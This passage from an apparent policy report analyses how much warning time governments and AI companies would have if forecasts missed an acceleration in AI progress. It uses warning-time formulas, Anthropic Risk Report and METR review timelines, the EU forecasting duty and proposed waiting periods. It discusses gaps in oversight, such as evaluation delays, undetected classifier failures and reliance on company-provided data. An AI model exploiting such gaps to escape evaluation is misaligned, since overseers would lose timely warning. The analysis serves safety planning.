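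Another reason for caution is that disagreement among forecasters measures only the part of their error that averaging removes. If their errors have variance σ² and correlation r, the expected variance between forecasts is σ² × (1 − r), while a large group's average still has an error variance of about σ² × r. If σ is 10 points and r is 0.3, the forecasts have a typical spread of 8.4 points and the average is typically wrong by about 5.5 points. If r is 0.9, the spread falls to 3.2 points but the average is typically wrong by about 9.5. Forecasters who rely on the same chart can therefore nearly all agree just before the trend changes.

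The upper end of the distribution has a better record as a warning. When Howerton and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the COVID-19 projections instead of the median, the share of increases they caught rose from 24% to 46%, but the share of predicted increases that happened fell from 45% to 38%. At those rates, for every 100 real increases, using the median would catch 24 and raise about 29 false alarms, while using the 95th percentile would catch 46 and raise about 75. That many false alarms may be acceptable for cheap precautions such as ordering extra tests, but not for closing schools.

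Revisions can also help readers anticipate a change. Economists revised their forecasts in the right direction as recessions approached, but by too little, so a first revision suggested that more would follow. Suppose an AI panel usually moves a third of the way to its eventual view at each survey. If its median rises from 160 to 163, a reader could expect it to end up near 169. Nobody has established how far AI forecasters move at a time, and they may start late. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Yet about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

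An organiser can also ask forecasters directly whether a trend will change. CSET called a departure from its statistical projection moderate if it was between 30% and 100% of the width of the 95% interval, and large if it was greater. If the intervals had been accurate, about four of the 16 quantities should have departed at least moderately. Twelve did, two of them by a large amount. The crowd's lower average error therefore came from a period when many trends were changing, which makes the result more relevant here but also means that the crowd was compared with unusually inaccurate projections.

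For AI, the question might be, "What is the chance that the best ECI score will rise at least 1.5 times as fast next year as it did over the past two years?" This wording requires forecasters to estimate the probability of acceleration, which someone who expects the old trend to continue might not consider if asked only for next year's score. The organiser should close the question before the year begins, a change CSET planned to make after its own trial.

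### What has evidence behind it

Asking forecasters directly about departures from a trend has produced the most encouraging results, although only in one small trial outside AI capabilities. Such questions would also be easy to add to existing surveys. Evidence from epidemics supports reporting the upper percentiles, provided that users can tolerate more false alarms. Auxiliary data improved epidemic forecasts but helped little during upswings, except where the data measured a cause of future growth. Rising variance failed as a warning sign in the real epidemic whose conditions most resembled those in AI.

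Laboratories' automation figures and conditional questions about automated research could plausibly give earlier notice of a change, but neither has a forecasting record. The automation figures deserve priority because they measure a possible cause of the next acceleration and are needed to resolve conditional questions about automation.

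## How much warning time remains if the forecasts miss the change?

No method tested so far reliably predicts abrupt changes. Governments and AI companies therefore need to know how much time they would have left if the forecasts missed one. That depends on how close current models are to a dangerous level of capability, and on how long people take to notice the change, test the models and report what they find.

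### The calculation

Warning time is what remains after subtracting two delays from the time until the dangerous level arrives:

warning time = D / v − d − e

When the change begins, the dangerous level is D index points away, and the true pace after the change is v. The detection delay is d, and evaluating the models and reporting the results takes time e.

Suppose capabilities are 15 points below the dangerous level. At 15 points a year, they would reach it in 12 months. If the pace doubles today, they would reach it in 6. If it then takes 3 months to detect the change and 2 months to evaluate and report, 1 month remains. A planner who trusted the old trend would have expected to have 10 months left after the same 2 months of evaluation and reporting.

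The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they are in the example.

| Input | Example | Better case | Warning time | Worse case | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 15 points | 30 points | 7 months | 7.5 points | −2 months |
| New pace, as a multiple of the old | 2 | 1.4 | 3.6 months | 3 | −1 month |
| Detection delay | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | −8 months |
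| Evaluation and reporting | 2 months | Half a month | 2.5 months | 4 months | −1 month |

A negative number means that the models reach the dangerous level before anyone reports that it is coming. The detection delay can reduce the warning time the most because its realistic range is so wide. Analysts took about a year to gather solid evidence of the speed-up at Anthropic. They first suspected it after four to six months, and even that delay would use up the whole month in the example, and in most cases more.

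Distance and pace affect the warning time more than detection delay does, for the same percentage change. Cutting the distance by 10% shortens the warning time by 0.6 months, while a 10% longer detection delay shortens it by 0.3 months. The distance is also hard to measure, because nobody knows which index score corresponds to a dangerous ability. If the danger begins 5 points lower than planners assumed, they have 2 months less warning at the faster pace.

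### How much margin would be enough?

One month is very little time to respond. Even the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took independent experts nine months to draft. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly compared with AI (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

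Companies can act faster than legislators, but even safeguards that are in place on time can fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers.

Planners can turn the calculation around and ask how far ahead of the dangerous level they should start to act. If r is the time needed to put safeguards in place, and all the times are in months, then:

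margin needed = v × (d + e + r) / 12

The next table assumes 2 months for evaluation and an old pace of 15 points a year.

| Response | Pace stays the same | Pace doubles, noticed after 3 months | Pace doubles, noticed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of safety work at a company | 4 points | 16 points | 39 points |
| Nine months to draft rules | 14 points | 35 points | 58 points |

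Starting to draft rules 35 points below the dangerous level would leave enough time to finish them if the pace of progress doubled and people noticed within three months. For comparison, the index places GPT-5 only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the pace never changed, however, work would start 28 months before the dangerous level when 11 would have been enough, or about 17 months too early.

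### When capability jumps

A jump in level removes part of the distance at once. If the jump is J points and the old pace then resumes, the time left is:

warning time = (D − J) / v − d − e

Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index. If a dangerous level were 15 points away, a jump of that size would leave 7 points, or 5.6 months at the old pace. Testing the new model reveals the jump, so there is no further detection delay, and 3.6 months would remain after evaluation. If the dangerous level were 8 points away, the jump would leave no warning time.

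Faster monitoring can't give advance warning in that second case, because the models go from below the dangerous level to at it from one day to the next. Better tests would only shorten the time that a dangerous model exists without anyone knowing. If the pace doubled instead, covering the same 8 points would take 3.2 months, so monthly tests would give three chances to notice.

Protection against a jump has to be in place before it happens. One option is to add the largest plausible jump to the margin. At the old pace, an 8-point allowance raises the margin for six weeks of safety work from 4 points to 12. The allowance is hard to choose, especially for a single ability. For example, Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting software flaws barely showed on the general index.

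Developers can also hold back every new model until someone has tested it. The jump still happens, but the developer decides when people can use the new model. This works only for models the developer controls, so it doesn't protect against a jump at a rival company or the theft of an untested model.

Infrequent testing can make steady progress look like a jump. If scores rise 30 points a year, an evaluator who reports every six months would find models 15 points better each time, which is the entire distance in the example.

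### A warning line that models may already have crossed

Anthropic's automated research provides the closest real case. In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because the best task-based tests had become too easy to be very informative.

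METR published its review of that part of the report on 5 November, after studying a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It did not conclude that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then, but thought they might plausibly have done so.

Two careful readers could disagree partly because of how Anthropic worded its policy. In the third version, the question was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could be read as doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and it clarified the definition in version 3.1.

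Under Cotra's square-root formula, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up efficiency gains by only 41%, while doubling the overall pace of progress might take about ten times as much labour. A company could therefore meet the productivity reading long before it met the overall-pace reading. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 uses the overall pace of progress.

Even a clearly defined threshold is hard to apply to an uncertain estimate. According to Brinsa, METR's figure from one indicator was 1.97, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning given METR's wide margin of error, but an answer of "less than two" meant that the threshold had not been crossed.

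Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's review. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

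The decision of 10 November was partly a forecast. Because the policy also covers expected progress, a good forecast could trigger it early, but with a poor one the company would have to wait for the data, as it would under an ordinary threshold.

METR's review came 113 days after 15 July. At the faster pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would have risen by 9 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If the early-warning line had been the dangerous level, and the July models had crossed it, the public would have learned this from an outside evaluator nearly four months late.

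The threshold was below the dangerous level, as an early-warning threshold should be, and METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low suggests that a margin remained. But the case shows only that the margin was large enough for those models. If progress speeds up again, the next 113 days will use up more of whatever margin is left.

Crossing the threshold also has limited consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 of the policy committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list covering security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable". This commitment doesn't slow development by itself, so its value depends on whether the company reaches the goals before more capable models arrive.

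### How often companies have to look

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing its Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have outside experts review them. The first two reports came out about six months apart. If a model crosses a threshold just after the period covered by one report ends, the next period will take another six months. In August, Anthropic published its report two weeks after the period ended, and METR's review followed twelve weeks later. On that schedule, a public outside judgement could take more than nine months, during which the index would rise about 23 points at a rate of 30 points a year.

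The February report, which covered the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, had a similar problem. METR published its review of the report on 8 May, after Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The review was still useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning, but it came too late to warn anyone about the company's best model.

Evaluations before release are faster. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called the assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. A two-week check like this greatly shortens the delay in the calculation, but it depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide.

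An evaluation before release can also start late from the public's point of view, because Anthropic's staff may already have been using the model for some time. The release date doesn't show how long. Brinsa reports that one of the most useful dates in METR's later assessment was the day most employees gained access to each model. If a model helps to build its successor, tests should start from that day.

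METR's deeper assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as employees (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These evaluators may need less time to reach a judgement because they won't have to start from scratch, but the arrangement is too new to have a track record.

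### The EU's forecasting duty

The European Union comes closest to making forecasts part of the rules. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it recognise that evaluation is integral to a model's entire life cycle and that they must keep assessing whether their safeguards work.

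At a meeting with these companies, the European Commission discussed a proposal for each to estimate when its future models may exceed the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. Providers would have to use structured forecasting methods, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The Commission is also considering aggregate forecasts across the industry.

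Such a duty could help with one of the hardest inputs, the distance to the next tier. Companies know their unreleased models and training plans, so they should be able to estimate this distance better than outsiders can. The duty would also create a record of dated forecasts to score. But an industry-wide aggregate would have the weaknesses described earlier if all the companies extended the same trend and the Commission reported only the median. A regulator would also need the early end of the distribution and an estimate of how it would move if the pace doubled.

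### A fixed wait for every new model

Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes a different kind of margin, a legislated speed limit on using AI to improve AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time. It is suited to abrupt changes because it applies to every frontier model, so nobody has to forecast or detect the change first.

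The amount of warning time determines what evaluators can do. Fourteen days is just enough for ten working days of access, as METR had with Mythos 5.1, but leaves no time to write up the results or act on them. METR's deeper assessment took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. That assessment covered the company's overall pace, so a check on a single model might be quicker.

The wait also delays later models, but by less than Amodei seems to want. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait. The median delay is about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. With a 14-day wait, the delays are about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain,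 and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps would lose less time.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a similar result for superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They calculate that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers continue to work with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. At 30 points a year, a 60-day wait would leave them about 5 points behind. Gould and Bostock used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

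They contrast this with Amodei's September essay, which argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Critics have been harsher about the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it optimistic to assume six further generations of Claude after AI starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each of the six would add only 12 weeks in total. The 14-day wait is more useful as practice for a longer one than as a margin on its own.

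### What a false alarm costs

Large margins and long waits are expensive if progress never speeds up, because in a fast-moving market a company that delays on a false alarm may lose customers to rivals that didn't. Anthropic has put off training its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial," Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

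Delaying AI could also harm patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, more people will die with every month of needless delay. He also opposes a general pause because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

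Lifland accepts that competition with China limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but he would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and on that view a few unnecessary months of pause matter little. Someone who expects safe methods soon would consider those months a real loss.

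Delaying training as a precaution can also add much less warning time than the length of the delay. In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start with better methods. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security and alignment work Anthropic does in that time.

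A rough calculation can help people decide whether to wait for an alarm. Suppose progress has a 25% chance of speeding up this year. Taking a precaution counts as a loss of 1 unit. It prevents all the harm from an acceleration if people take it in advance, but only three quarters if they wait for the alarm, because less time remains. Suppose also that the alarm never misses a real acceleration but has the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found in their simulations. It then sounds in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.38 = 53.5% of years. The table shows the average yearly loss under each policy, including both the precaution and any harm.

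| Harm from an acceleration if nobody acts | Never act | Act on the alarm | Act in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 5 units | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 20 units | 5.00 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

Waiting for the alarm is the cheapest policy only when the harm is moderate. When the harm is large, the part that a late response can't prevent costs more than acting every year. If a late response prevented only half the harm, waiting would never be the cheapest policy. It would be better to do nothing about small harms and to act in advance against larger ones.

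A monitoring system is therefore worth much less if the response takes too long. The same calculation also favours different policies for different precautions. Before any alarm, governments and companies can prepare evaluations, improve security and agree on who has the authority to stop a release, because this work costs relatively little and most of it remains useful if the alarm is false. Long pauses cost far more, so the case for starting one on a first, uncertain alarm depends on how much harm a late response would fail to prevent.
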